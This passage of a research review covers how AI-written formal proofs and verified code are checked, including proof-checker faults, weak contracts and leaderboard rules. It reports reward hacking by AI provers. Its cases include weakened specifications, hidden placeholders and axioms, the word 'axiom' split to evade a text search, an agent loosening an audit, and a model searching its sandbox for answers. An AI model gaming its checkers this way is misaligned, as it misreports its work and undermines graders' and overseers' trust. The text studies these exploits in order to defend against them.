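- Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, let the model fill only marked gaps in the file. A script then scans the new text for known bypasses. They worried that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in the next, which would erase the specification between them, but this didn't happen.
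- The project behind the Verus training set computes a hash of each function's specification before and after, and rejects the file if any hash changes.
- *TLA-Verus* uses a tool called lynette, which parses both files and requires the contracts, the executable code and the definitions used in specifications to be identical.

The last of those requirements is easy to overlook. The check in the thesis's first experiment compared only the `requires` and `ensures` clauses, so a model could apparently have left `ensures Sorted(a)` alone and redefined `Sorted` to be true of every array. Comparator prevents this in Lean by comparing every definition that the statement depends on.

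### When the contract asks too little

Even an unmodified contract can be too weak. In one example from the thesis, a programming problem about packing cowbells into boxes, the Dafny contract required only that the answer be at least 0. The model returned 0 and got full reward. In another task, the contract referred to a helper function that computed the answer, so the model called the helper.

Bursuc and colleagues partly prevent the second problem with ghost functions, which specifications can use but running code can't call. A model can still copy the formula out of the helper, and for some tasks that formula may be the whole solution.

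In the thesis's experiments, a verified program scores 1 and one that only compiles scores 0.1. In the first experiment, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.539. A language model then rated a larger collection of tasks, and a filter kept 1,149 of 2,334. Training on those ended with a held-out reward of only 0.097. Weak contracts probably explain part of the difference, but the filter also removed easy tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the first score was due to weak contracts.

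Bursuc and colleagues measured the problem more directly by reading five successful solutions for each language and problem source. About 9% had contracts that were too weak, and another 15% had contracts that translated the original problem poorly. These figures are rough, since the sample was small and small sources counted as much as large ones, but they are high enough to matter when two models' scores differ by a few points.

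*ExVerus* (2026) found many tautological conditions in a set of Verus tasks translated from Dafny. It asked a language model five times whether each task was trivial and took the majority answer, which left 67 usable tasks. Zhao and colleagues had experts write the contracts instead. On some of the harder problems, they also dropped one clause at a time and showed that each omission allowed unwanted behaviour. For example, a sorting contract that doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input allows a program to return any sorted list.

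Zhao and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each verified program used the algorithm the task asked for. In Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash verified 55.8% of the problems, but only 40.3% also passed the judge, which rejected 12 of the 43 verified programs. In Lean, GPT-5.3 Codex's count fell from 18 programs to 9. Some of the rejected programs used `sorry` or assumed a contradiction, which an ordinary placeholder check should have caught. Others were validly verified but used a simpler algorithm, which the contract didn't forbid. Only the programs in the first group are false passes, and the judge can also make mistakes.

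The problem is worse when the model writes the contract itself. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes Dafny and translates it to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs for HumanEval, a popular set of coding problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, so Dafny had checked things like termination but not whether the answers were right. Most of the programs passed the benchmark's tests, but the "verified" label was little evidence that they were correct.

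Vempaty and colleagues propose a quick check that requires at least one `ensures` clause to mention a predicate or function from a separate specification file. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs passed. This figure is easy to misread because the check rejects good contracts like `ensures r == 2 * x`, which needs no separate definition, and accepts a named predicate that is always true. The check is more useful as a rule for a pipeline designed around it than as a measure of other people's contracts.

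The VeriContest benchmark includes a stronger test, Post2Exe, which turns the `ensures` clause into a program and checks that the program accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's full evaluation, which includes this test, to 1,316 programs from their own system that had been verified and had passed hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) passed. The evaluation also compares preconditions, so weak `ensures` clauses may not account for every failure.

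### When the running program isn't the verified one

Dafny verifies Dafny code, but the program that runs may be a translation into Python or Rust. The proof doesn't cover the translator, the libraries or the code that passes inputs to the program. Hidden tests can catch mistakes in these parts and can also reveal contracts that require too little.

Vempaty and colleagues ran such tests on programs in which every component had passed Dafny and their contract check. On two Rust benchmarks, 124 of 1,080 programs (11%) and 229 of 1,545 (15%) failed. They treat these failures as a rough measure of bad contracts, but note that faults in the translation or the test setup could also cause them.

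The test harness in *AxDafny* (2026) verifies each solution, compiles it to Python and runs it against a competition's tests. It also supplies its own versions of some Dafny runtime features, because the compiled programs were often too slow. The tests therefore run code that the proof doesn't cover, though the substitution seems reasonable.

Sometimes the proof covers only part of a program. The verified compression library tested on kirancodes.me had theorems about compressing and decompressing data, but none about reading ZIP archives. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million test runs, but the archive reader crashed on a 156-byte file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes. A grader should therefore check that every function a program runs has a contract and a proof before scoring the whole program as verified.

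### The systems side by side

The last column leaves out the kernel and the statement, which every grader has to trust.

| System | Placeholder | Assumption report | Second checker | Main extra trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | `sorry`, `admit` | `#print axioms` | `leanchecker` (same kernel); nanoda, con-leche and others | The compiler, if the grader permits native evaluation |
| Rocq | `Admitted` | `Print Assumptions` | `rocqchk` (mostly the same kernel code) | Compiled evaluation, which the report doesn't show |
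| Isabelle | `sorry` | `thm_oracles`, plus a search for added axioms | None by default; can record proof terms | The ML system that protects the theorem type |
| HOL Light | `CHEAT_TAC` | `axioms()`, for the whole session | Candle, by rerunning the scripts | OCaml, including its unsafe conversion |
| Dafny | `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}` | `dafny audit`, for the whole program | None; the grader can rerun the verifier | Z3, the translation into formulas, and the compiler |
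| Verus | `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` | A scan for constructs the submission added | None; the grader can rerun the verifier | Z3, the translation into formulas, and the Rust compiler |

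## Whether AI provers exploit checkers

How strictly any of these systems should check a submission depends on what its author might do. The Lean manual tells graders to treat every unreviewed AI proof as malicious. Whether that is too cautious depends on how AI provers behave when a checker has a fault.

### The argument for assuming the worst

GasStationManager made the case in May 2025, shortly after the false passes by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 came to light. It doesn't assume that a model wants to cheat:

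1. Training rewards a model for any proof that the checker accepts.
2. Checkers have faults.
3. A model that makes enough attempts will find some of them.
4. So some accepted proofs will be false, and training will make them more common.

Step 1 holds for any prover that learns from a checker's verdict, and training can reinforce a false pass unusually strongly. In GRPO, a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. The standard version scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If 16 of 32 attempts pass, each pass scores 1. If only one passes, it scores about 5.6. A false pass on a problem the model can't otherwise solve therefore influences training much more than a routine success.

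Jason Rute questioned step 2 in the same discussion. Rute thought a well-designed checker would leave only a small amount of heavily inspected code to attack. The kernel bugs of summer 2026 are evidence against this, although verified kernels have since brought it closer to being true. The grader's statement can also be at fault. *h1*, a system from researchers at Meta that keeps an existing language model working on a Lean proof, disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture because the statement lacked a hypothesis.

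Step 3 is the least certain. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Experiments outside theorem proving suggest that whether a model exploits its checker depends on the checker. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model learned to answer mathematics questions, with a small language model grading its answers. After about 450 training iterations, the grader's scores diverged sharply from a stronger model's. Most of the exploits were single symbols or gibberish that the small grader accepted. A rule-based grader in the same study resisted such exploits, and a proof checker is more like a rule-based grader than a language model.

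Coding models show the same dependence. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 700 solutions that found shortcuts in 60, usually memorised sample answers. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test, so the shortcuts earned almost no credit on the benchmark. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents could find the code they were supposed to write in a project's history or in leftover copies. They copied it to earn rewards during training, and did the same on two coding benchmarks. Tests can't distinguish copied code from an honest solution, because the copied code works.

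False passes don't always crowd out real ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a condition for this. If the checker accepts a share p of all attempts, and a share q of those are false, then real passes make up p(1 − q) of all attempts. Suppose p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 5% to 20%. The score rises by ten points, but real passes fall from 57% to 56% of attempts. In the paper's simulations, runs that started with the same p and q could turn out differently, depending on the attempts the checker rejected.

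The argument therefore gives a grader good reason to expect some false passes, but no way to predict how many.

### Stumbling, reinforcement and seeking

A model may trigger a checker fault by accident while writing a real proof. DeepSeek's false passes may have started this way. Rute pointed out that people on the chat hadn't seen the model's reasoning, and that the model may have treated `apply?` as a legitimate step. In the miniF2F proof, `apply?` replaced the proof of a true inequality, so the model was not trying to prove a false statement.

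Training may then make the model produce the same pattern more often because the pattern earned a reward. Rute described the DeepSeek case this way, writing that the model had "learned" a combination that made Lean 4.9.0 skip its checks. This could happen without the model recognising the pattern as a trick.

A model may also seek out a fault on purpose. The best evidence would be the model stating the plan in its reasoning, or trying to hide it.

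A grader usually can't tell from the proof alone which of these happened, and has to reject the proof in any case. The difference matters more to the model's developer. If the model found the fault by accident, fixing the checker is enough. If training reinforced exploiting the fault, the developer may also need to return to an earlier copy of the model. A model that searches for faults will probably look for another one after the fix.

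### Documented cases

The clearest case of reinforcement comes from the Chinese company Meituan, where *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes training a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. Around step 80, the pass rate surged because the model was exploiting the reward. The team repaired the reward and resumed training from that step.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* lists nine patterns of cheating. Its checker now looks for tricks such as changing the theorem's conditions and adding axioms, neither of which requires a bug in Lean. The new check parses the submission into a syntax tree and compares it with the original statement. This is a sensible fix, though it compares syntax, whereas Comparator compares the elaborator's output.

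A reinforced habit may outlast the training that produced it. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran three published provers without training them further, and audited the axioms behind every proof that compiled. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model produced PutnamBench proofs that passed a scan for `sorry` but depended on `sorryAx`. The audit removed this many:

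| Attempts per problem | Independent attempts | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

The tree search proposes several plans for a proof and spends more attempts on plans that have already produced compiling proofs. A false pass leads to more attempts on a plan just as a real one does, which might explain the higher counts. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the counts to the search, which seems right because the search also changes the model's input before each attempt. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it must already have tended to produce false passes. The model was DeepSeek's, and its training used a checker with a fault of this kind, which suggests but doesn't prove that the tendency came from training.

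There is less evidence that AI provers deliberately seek out exploits. The strongest example is the FormalQualBench submission that assembled the word "axiom" from two fragments, which is hard to explain except as a way to avoid a text search. The agent that loosened the axiom audit in the MIP* = RE project also changed the check instead of the proof. During work on *h1*, a model used Lean's interactive interface like a shell to search the sandbox's files for a stored solution. None existed, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened. None of these agents found a new bug in Lean.

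### What people close to Lean report

In December 2026, Breitner called the worry about agents secretly exploiting Lean bugs "theoretical". The only cases he had seen were publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky and agents explicitly asked to look for bugs. A year earlier, Rute wrote that it "has been rare so far" for AI systems to exploit Lean's quirks to make a proof look believable. AXLE's developers also consider such attacks rare.

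The bugs that AI helped find in 2026 don't contradict this, because people directed the work, as Ramana Kumar did in the Collatz case.

Leonardo de Moura sounds more worried. In March 2026, he wrote that AI companies' systems sometimes try to cheat. A comment made after the Collatz case, reproduced in Openwall (2026), describes AIs as "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". The summer's discoveries support that claim about ability. De Moura's March remark about behaviour is compatible with Breitner's, because a system can cheat by adding an axiom or changing a theorem, much as Meituan's model did, without exploiting any bug in Lean.

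People who maintain public tools mostly see published proofs. A company that catches its model cheating during training can fix the reward and say nothing. The lack of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence that published proofs don't exploit checkers, but weak evidence that models don't exploit them during training.

### How h1 decides what counts

The h1 system doesn't train a model, but its rules would work for training too. The model edits a Lean file, sees errors and open goals after every edit, and submits the file when it thinks the proof is finished. If the validator rejects the file, the model continues with a summary of what went wrong. The rules are looser during this work than at the end:

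| What the model uses | While exploring | In the final proof |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` or `admit` | Allowed; h1 shows the goal left open at each gap | Rejected |
| `native_decide` | Allowed as evidence that a claim is true | Rejected |
| `decide` | Allowed | Allowed |
| New helper lemmas and definitions | Allowed | Allowed |
| New axioms | Discouraged, since they don't help towards acceptance | Rejected |
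| A changed statement | Forbidden | Rejected, except for an approved form of disproof |

Banning placeholders throughout would make the model's work harder, because leaving a gap is a good way to see what remains to be proved. Allowing them is safe because h1 gives no credit for an unfinished file. A training pipeline could also allow them safely by basing its reward only on the final verdict.

The final check works as follows:

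1. Before the model starts, h1 compiles the original statement and stores the result where the model can't reach it.
2. It copies only the submitted source file into a fresh sandbox with no network, and compiles it against read-only libraries.
3. It runs SafeVerify on the two compiled files, with only the three standard axioms permitted.
4. h1 accepts the proof only if SafeVerify reports success and exits without an error.

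The developers chose SafeVerify partly because it can accept a disproof and partly because Comparator's sandbox didn't work on their system. They also screened the proofs of a rival system, AxProverBase, for `native_decide` and removed 35 accepted proofs across nine runs.

To discourage cheating, the instructions also tell the model that the sandbox contains no finished proof and that metaprograms can't get around the final check. A second model writes the summaries between attempts, and its instructions forbid it to present a cheating plan as a way forward. On six open Erdős problems, one attempt with these detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions. But the detailed instructions also cover tools and persistence, so the result doesn't show how much the warnings about cheating helped. A model can ignore instructions, so the score still depends on the validator.

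### Noticing a fault nobody knows about

Strict rules don't help if the checker has an unknown fault. GasStationManager suggested adding canaries, which are statements known to be false, to the training set. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it has a fault. When nobody knows whether a statement is true, the set can include both the statement and its negation. The checker has a fault if it accepts proofs of both.

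Rute doubted that canaries would catch everything, because a language model may not try to prove something obviously false. The canaries would therefore have to look plausible. Discarding every model that a canary catches is also risky, since the remaining models may be the ones that avoid canaries and cheat elsewhere.

The other suggestion was to have a language model read each proof without access to Lean. In GasStationManager's test, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 both flagged the faulty `apply?` step in DeepSeek's miniF2F proof, but both also rejected a valid proof because they couldn't follow its chained tactics. Newer models should do better than these 2025 ones, but this kind of review is more useful for choosing proofs to investigate than for deciding scores.

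### The $256 wager

The bet between Max and Thomas is about whether experts would catch a false proof quickly. Max wins if all of the following happen within a year of the bet's publication in 2026:

- Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- The proof draws discussion, for example on the Lean community's chat because it claims a significant result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time on it.
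- Despite this attention, it takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed. The statement may be subtly wrong, or the proof may exploit a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean.

Otherwise Thomas wins. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

Both expect AI systems to cheat. Max expects companies to train heavily on Lean because it gives automatic verdicts, and argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. Max wonders whether some of the kernel bugs OpenAI reported came up during reward hacking rather than a deliberate search. Max's experience in cybersecurity suggests that nobody can rule out a clever attack in advance.

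Thomas thinks exploits are brittle. Hiding something with a metaprogram requires distinctive commands, which reviewers know to look for. If the exploit is in the proof term, experts can still probe the exported file in many ways. He is more worried about exploits hidden in enormous proofs, and admits that his analysis barely covers misleading statements.

The result will be hard to interpret. The conditions don't specify which kernels Comparator has to run, and nanoda may reject a false proof that the official kernel accepts. Max and Thomas say they would treat a win for Max as a sign of serious misalignment, but an honest mistake in the statement would also meet the conditions, and apparently so would an exploit that a person had requested. Thomas would win if a false proof went unnoticed all year. False passes in private training runs don't count for either side.

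### Could a weak checker teach deception?

Max and Thomas also worry that if training with a faulty checker teaches a model to fool both the Lean kernel and the systems that monitor it, the model may become good at fooling people too.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) summarises two studies of the possible wider effects of learning to reward hack. *School of Reward Hacks* found that fine-tuning a model on examples of reward hacking can cause other misaligned behaviour. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* studied whether models that learn to game simple tasks go on to tamper with the reward itself. Neither study involved a proof checker.

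*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It rewards a model for claiming without proof that a statement is derivable, whether or not the claim is true. The honest alternative is to produce a certificate that a verifier can check, and models that are better at producing certificates bluff less. If the same holds for Lean, the incentive to cheat should be greatest on problems beyond a prover's ability, where the GRPO calculation also gives a false pass the most weight.

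The effect on honesty probably also depends on how the model got the false pass. A model that disguises an axiom to get past a filter may be practising deception, whereas one that mistakes `apply?` for a valid step is only learning bad Lean.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether learning to exploit a faulty checker changes a prover's honesty on unrelated tasks. A researcher could train two copies of a prover, one against a checker with a known fault and one against a repaired version, then compare their honesty on those tasks. A team that had saved its model after a surge like Meituan's, and then retrained from an earlier step, would already have both copies.

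## Rules of leaderboards and competitions

Leaderboards, unlike training, are public, and a company that sells a prover has good reason to want first place. Organisers of leaderboards and competitions have made very different choices about which checks to apply, what entrants must reveal, and what to do when a problem turns out to be wrong.

### Who runs the check

The Lean developers' benchmark, lean-eval, has the clearest rule. According to *lean eval*, a problem counts as solved if and only if Comparator accepts the solution. The check always uses two kernels, the official one and nanoda, and entrants can't change that. Entrants can work in Lean 4.35.0 or a release candidate of 4.36.0, each with its own pinned Mathlib. Automated tests confirm that every problem compiles on both versions, but not that it means the same on both.

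Comparator can't identify who wrote a proof. In April, leanprover's *lean-eval-leaderboard* (2026) explained that the submitter types in the model's name, and that describing how the model produced the solution is optional. One person can claim the same problem under several models' names. The leaderboard is therefore strong evidence that somebody has a proof, but weaker evidence that a particular model found it unaided.

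*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee, Jennings and colleagues, 2024) accepts a result only with a paper or preprint that describes the general method. Entrants send their proofs to the maintainers for verification. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company submitted solutions to all 672 Lean problems on 25 August 2026 and that the result appeared on the leaderboard the same day. An earlier batch, described in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025), took a week. PutnamBench's main page doesn't name the tool the maintainers use, list the axioms they permit or mention native evaluation.

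The older benchmark miniF2F has no central judge. Developers choose a copy of the problems, run their own checks and publish the score.

Formal entries at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had no common rules either. According to a comment on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, no formal agreements or regulations governed AI participation. The IMO Grand Challenge had proposed giving the AI each problem in Lean and requiring a proof that the kernel could check within 10 minutes. In *Suggested formalization conventions*, Myers (2025) wanted all entrants in a given year to use the same Lean version. Myers then published unofficial Lean statements of that year's problems in *IMO 2025 problem statements* (2025), and wrote that developers who reported Lean results without agreeing on shared statements would have "earned criticism for evading comparability".

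Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs of five problems. The proofs used `native_decide`. In a discussion that Rute (2025) opened, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Niels Voss recounts that Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded that they were fine but a little scary, because they set off runtime errors. If the competition had published a rule on native evaluation, a volunteer would not have had to make that judgment afterwards. No rules for formal entries at the 2026 olympiad seem to have been published either.

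The table leaves out two projects that don't rank entrants. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures is mainly a collection of statements, so anyone who proves one has to arrange for the proof to be checked. The Lean developers' comparator.live lets people run that check without installing anything. Leanprover's *comparator-live* (2026) describes it as an online playground for Comparator.

| | lean-eval | PutnamBench | miniF2F | 2025 olympiad, formal entries |
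|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the check | Organisers | Organisers | Each developer | Each developer |
| Must proofs be public? | No, but release after two months is the default | No; an older README asked entrants not to post them | No common rule | No common rule; Harmonic posted its proofs |
| Permitted axioms | Those in each problem's configuration file | Not stated on the main page | No common rule | No common rule |
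| Native evaluation | Fails unless that file permits its axioms | Not stated on the main page | No common rule | No common rule; Harmonic used it |
| Pinned version | Two supported versions | Lean 4.27.0 in August 2026, according to *h1* | Depends on the copy | Myers proposed a single version |
| Checking tool | Comparator with two kernels | Not stated on the main page | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
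| Attempts or compute disclosed | Optional description | Paper on the method; many entries give the number of attempts | Developer's choice | No common rule |
| Errors in a statement | Maintainers number each revision | Maintainers accept corrections, including from entrants | Rival corrected copies | Myers asked for reports of mistakes |

A ranking can be biased even if proofs are checked strictly. According to Lean's leaderboard page, Harmonic's prover Aristotle is at a disadvantage, because the organisers usually dropped a problem as too easy if Aristotle could solve it with a single query. They didn't drop problems based on other provers' results.

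The libraries that entrants may use can also affect how hard a problem is. Solutions on lean-eval may import a few libraries besides Mathlib, including one on the classification of finite simple groups. One of the benchmark's problems is the Gorenstein–Walter theorem, which covers a particular family of those groups, so importing the full classification would presumably make the theorem much easier to prove. The import currently fails because the library's version doesn't match.

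### The rival copies of miniF2F

miniF2F shows what happens when nobody is in charge of the statements. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the formal problems with the English originals, and released a corrected version called miniF2F-v2. They also scored systems differently. The AI reads a problem in English, writes its own Lean statement and proves it, and gets credit only if the formal proof corresponds to the original problem. The best combination of existing models reached about 36%. This is closer to sitting the olympiad, but a grader can't leave the last condition to Comparator, because there is no trusted Lean statement to compare with.

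Harmonic made another corrected copy of miniF2F. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks and found no certified faults in it, compared with 8 in each of the two forms of miniF2F-v2. In the Lean 4 copy that Kaiyu Yang maintains, they found 13 in an early version and 6 in the current one.

A count of zero doesn't mean that a copy is faithful. One miniF2F problem defines an operation a * b = aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for 2 * 6. Harmonic's version drops the operation and asks for a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100. The statement is true, so no counterexample search will flag it, but it removes most of the reading comprehension that the original problem required.

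Two copies can also pose different problems under the same name. For problem 2 of the 1962 olympiad, one version starts from

√(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2

and Harmonic's takes the square root of the left-hand side before comparing it with 1/2. The upper bounds on x are then 1 − √31/8 and 1 − √127/32. Both theorems are true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the first version as missing the condition that the left-hand side is positive, but anything greater than 1/2 is positive already. The real discrepancy is that the two copies contain different inequalities.

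### The June 2026 audit

Those examples come from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the widest check of Lean benchmarks so far. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 13 versions of five benchmarks, a total of 10,318 entries including duplicates.

Their checkers look for risky expressions and then try to rule out the risk. Lean defines division by zero as 0, for example, so when a checker finds a/b, it tries to prove that b can't be 0 and warns if it fails. Other checkers search for counterexamples or try to derive a contradiction from a theorem's hypotheses.

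| Benchmark | Entries | Findings | Certified | Certified per 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH, full | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 | 2.5 |
| FormalMATH, lite | 425 | 213 | 6 | 1.4 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 | 64 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 | 1.3 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 | 0.3 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244 to 488 each | 37 to 193 each | 0 to 13 each | 0 to 2.7 |

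The last column isn't a defect rate, because one entry can have several findings and the checkers can't detect when a well-formed statement has the wrong meaning.

The audit counted 199 axiom declarations in ProverBench, and these apparently make up nearly all of ProverBench's certified faults and half of the audit's total of 398. An axiom in a problem file is a hazard, but it doesn't show that the problem is false or vacuous. Without the 199, the whole audit has about 2 certified findings per 100 entries.

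Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and judged 42 of them to be real issues. They also asked language models to compare formal statements with the English. On 92 problems with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. The method is good enough for choosing what a person should read first.

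People make mistakes in this work too. The audit's leading example of a missing hypothesis is an exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook. The Lean version omits the assumption that the vector space V is finite-dimensional. The exercise is to show that, for a linear map from V, some subspace U of V meets the null space only at zero and has the same image as V. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that this can fail in infinite dimensions. But given the axiom of choice, every subspace has a complement, and any complement of the null space works as U, so the Lean statement is true and more general than the textbook's.

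Correcting faulty problem statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. Of the corrected versions, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model solved 3 and Kimina-Prover's 8-billion-parameter model solved 2. In ProofNet, however, many of the faulty statements were too easy, and repairing them lowered the pass rates.

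For whoever runs the tests, the audit recommends:

- a Lean version with known faults patched
- an axiom check on every proof
- a ban or tight restrictions on `native_decide`
- no axioms in problem files or anything they import
- a published list of the tactics allowed, and a saved copy of each exact proof
- the strictest available checks when the verdict is a training reward

For the problem files, it recommends naming the Lean and Mathlib versions and turning off `autoImplicit`, the option that lets Lean turn a mistyped name into an extra parameter. Soon after PutnamBench's release, Eric Wieser reported that this option had added nonsensical quantifiers to a handful of its statements, in a thread that Tsoukalas had opened on the Lean community's chat (Tsoukalas 2024, *PutnamBench*).

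Running Comparator covers most of the first list. According to the audit, Comparator doesn't address the `apply?` fault, but this seems wrong, because Comparator looks up each required theorem by name and would find it missing.

### How little it takes to change a ranking

Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025* lists a version of Hilbert with 88 problems solved and Goedel-Prover-V2 with 86. If all of Goedel-Prover-V2's passes were real, two false passes by Hilbert would mean the systems were tied, and three, or 3.4% of Hilbert's total, would mean Goedel-Prover-V2 was ahead.

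The ranking can also be wrong when both systems have the same error rate. Suppose each pass by either system has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. Both systems would lose about four problems on average, but chance alone would put Goedel ahead about one time in five and produce a tie about one time in nine.

This ranking is uncertain even without false passes. The same listing gives Hilbert 13.3% and Goedel 13.4%, so their order depends on which column a reader looks at. Hilbert's percentage fits a total of 660 problems, while Goedel's fits a total between 640 and 644. PutnamBench has grown over the years, and each percentage apparently uses the benchmark's size at the time of scoring.

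DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is listed with 47 solved problems, but DeepSeek's paper reported 49. The maintainers may have removed two after checking the proofs, or the problem statements may have changed between the paper and the listing.

Faulty problems matter most near the top of a leaderboard. Logical Intelligence corrected 28 PutnamBench statements while working towards its perfect score. If all 28 had been unprovable, a prover that solved every sound problem would have scored 644 out of 672, or 95.8%. Wizwand has listed a best score of 668, which is four problems short of perfect, a seventh of the number corrected.

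The number of attempts can matter more than either kind of error. In March 2025, Tsoukalas reported that the Self-play Theorem Prover led PutnamBench with 8 problems solved, one more than Goedel-Prover. But it had made 4,096 attempts at each problem, eight times as many as Goedel-Prover. In the same thread, Will Sawin advised comparing systems at equal compute. Few leaderboard organizers can require that, but they can publish how much compute each entrant used.

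Logical Intelligence is unusually open about its costs. It first ran its prover, Aleph, with a limit of $100 per problem, then reran the unsolved problems with limits of $300 and then $1,000. A last run allowed another $500 for each of the few that remained. The solutions cost $49,714 in total, or about $74 each, and the most expensive cost $1,469. These figures include failed attempts, except those made before the company corrected a faulty statement.

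Aleph also called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, or about 1.7 million times for the benchmark. A checker fault that turned up once in 100,000 calls would have appeared about 17 times during the search. The maintainers' separate check of the finished proofs keeps such a fault out of the score, provided their checker doesn't have the same fault.

### Credit for a problem that was wrong

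When a statement contains a mistake, an ordinary grader gives credit rather arbitrarily, because nobody can score if the mistake makes the theorem false, and everybody can if it makes the hypotheses contradictory.

One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerns an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. The Lean version originally expressed "minimal" by requiring that no number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places always leaves it unchanged, so the hypotheses contradicted each other. A model derived a contradiction from them and "proved" the theorem without any combinatorics. Comparator would accept this proof because it is valid for the statement in the challenge file. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the problem.

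When a statement is false, a grader could accept a proof of its negation. *h1* allows an approved form of disproof. A good argument for this policy is that the prover settled the question it was given and proved that the statement was faulty. But a disproof is often trivial when the error is a typo. For example, a one-line calculation may disprove a theorem about positive integers that accidentally includes 0, and this does not show whether the prover could solve the original competition problem.

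PutnamBench corrects a misstated problem and gives credit for proving the new version. Aleph had both the Lean and English statements, and proposed a correction when they did not match. The company behind Aleph checked each proposal by hand, and the PutnamBench maintainers accepted all 28. Aleph's first run had left out every problem whose statement had changed.

This policy improves the benchmark for everyone, but it lets an entrant propose the theorem that it will then get credit for proving, so the entrant would benefit from a correction that is too weak. Nothing suggests that any of the 28 corrections was too weak, but the maintainers' review is essential. Earlier entrants had to work with the old statements, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Aleph's.

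When a problem is found to be faulty, the fairest approach is probably to remove it from every existing score, separately credit whoever found the fault, and restore the problem once entrants have had a chance to try the corrected version. The revision numbers on lean-eval would make this fairly easy to administer.

### Finding the answer as well as the proof

About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer, such as a number or a set of functions, as well as a proof. PutnamBench can therefore be run in two ways. In the easier version, the organisers write the correct answer into the theorem and the prover only has to prove it. In the harder version, the prover has to supply both the answer and the proof.

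The difference is large because finding the answer can be the hardest part. But in July 2025, PutnamBench's leaderboard for the harder version was still empty, as Oktai Tatanov pointed out in the thread that Myers opened. All the ranked provers had been given the answer.

Tsoukalas gave mainly practical reasons for supplying the answer. Nobody had a general definition of an acceptable closed-form answer, and a prover could otherwise restate the question as its answer. At the time, provers could solve almost none of the problems even with the answer supplied.

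All five non-geometry problems at the 2025 olympiad ask for an answer, which Myers's statements leave blank. Jason Rute expected people to criticise any system that didn't find its own answers, because Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had set that standard in 2024. Rute called finding the answers "hard mode", and noted that others preferred the name "standard mode" because human contestants have to find them too.

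Both scores are informative if the leaderboard reports them separately. *CombiBench* separates its data this way. Liu (2025) announced versions with and without solutions, along with a method for evaluating problems where the prover fills in the answer.

Some lean-eval problems ask for whole definitions. In one, the solver has to define the genus and the Jacobian of an algebraic curve, then prove several theorems that the real Jacobian satisfies. In the version on Lean's leaderboard, the theorems that relate the Jacobian to its curve all assume that the curve has a point with coordinates in the base field. Some curves have no such point, and for those a solver could apparently define the Jacobian as a single point and the genus as 0 and still prove everything required.

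According to Comparator's documentation, such definitions need an extra check, but lean-eval's published rule relies on Comparator alone. For this kind of problem, the organisers should either add theorems until only the intended definition satisfies them or have someone read the definitions.

### Public and private proofs

Tsoukalas and colleagues chose not to publish proofs with PutnamBench because AI developers might train on them and spoil the benchmark. An older PutnamBench README also contained an instruction to entrants not to post their proofs publicly. Without public proofs, outsiders can't check the scores, so people on the Lean chat couldn't work out how many of DeepSeek's PutnamBench results were real.

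The argument for secrecy has weakened. PutnamBench's main page still rules out direct contamination on the grounds that no formal proofs of its problems exist, but provers have now solved them all, and some of the proofs are public. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* links to proofs of all twelve problems from the 2025 competition, with the time and number of tokens (pieces of text the model processed) for each one. AxiomProver solved eight by the end of the competition and the other four, marked with an asterisk, over the following days.

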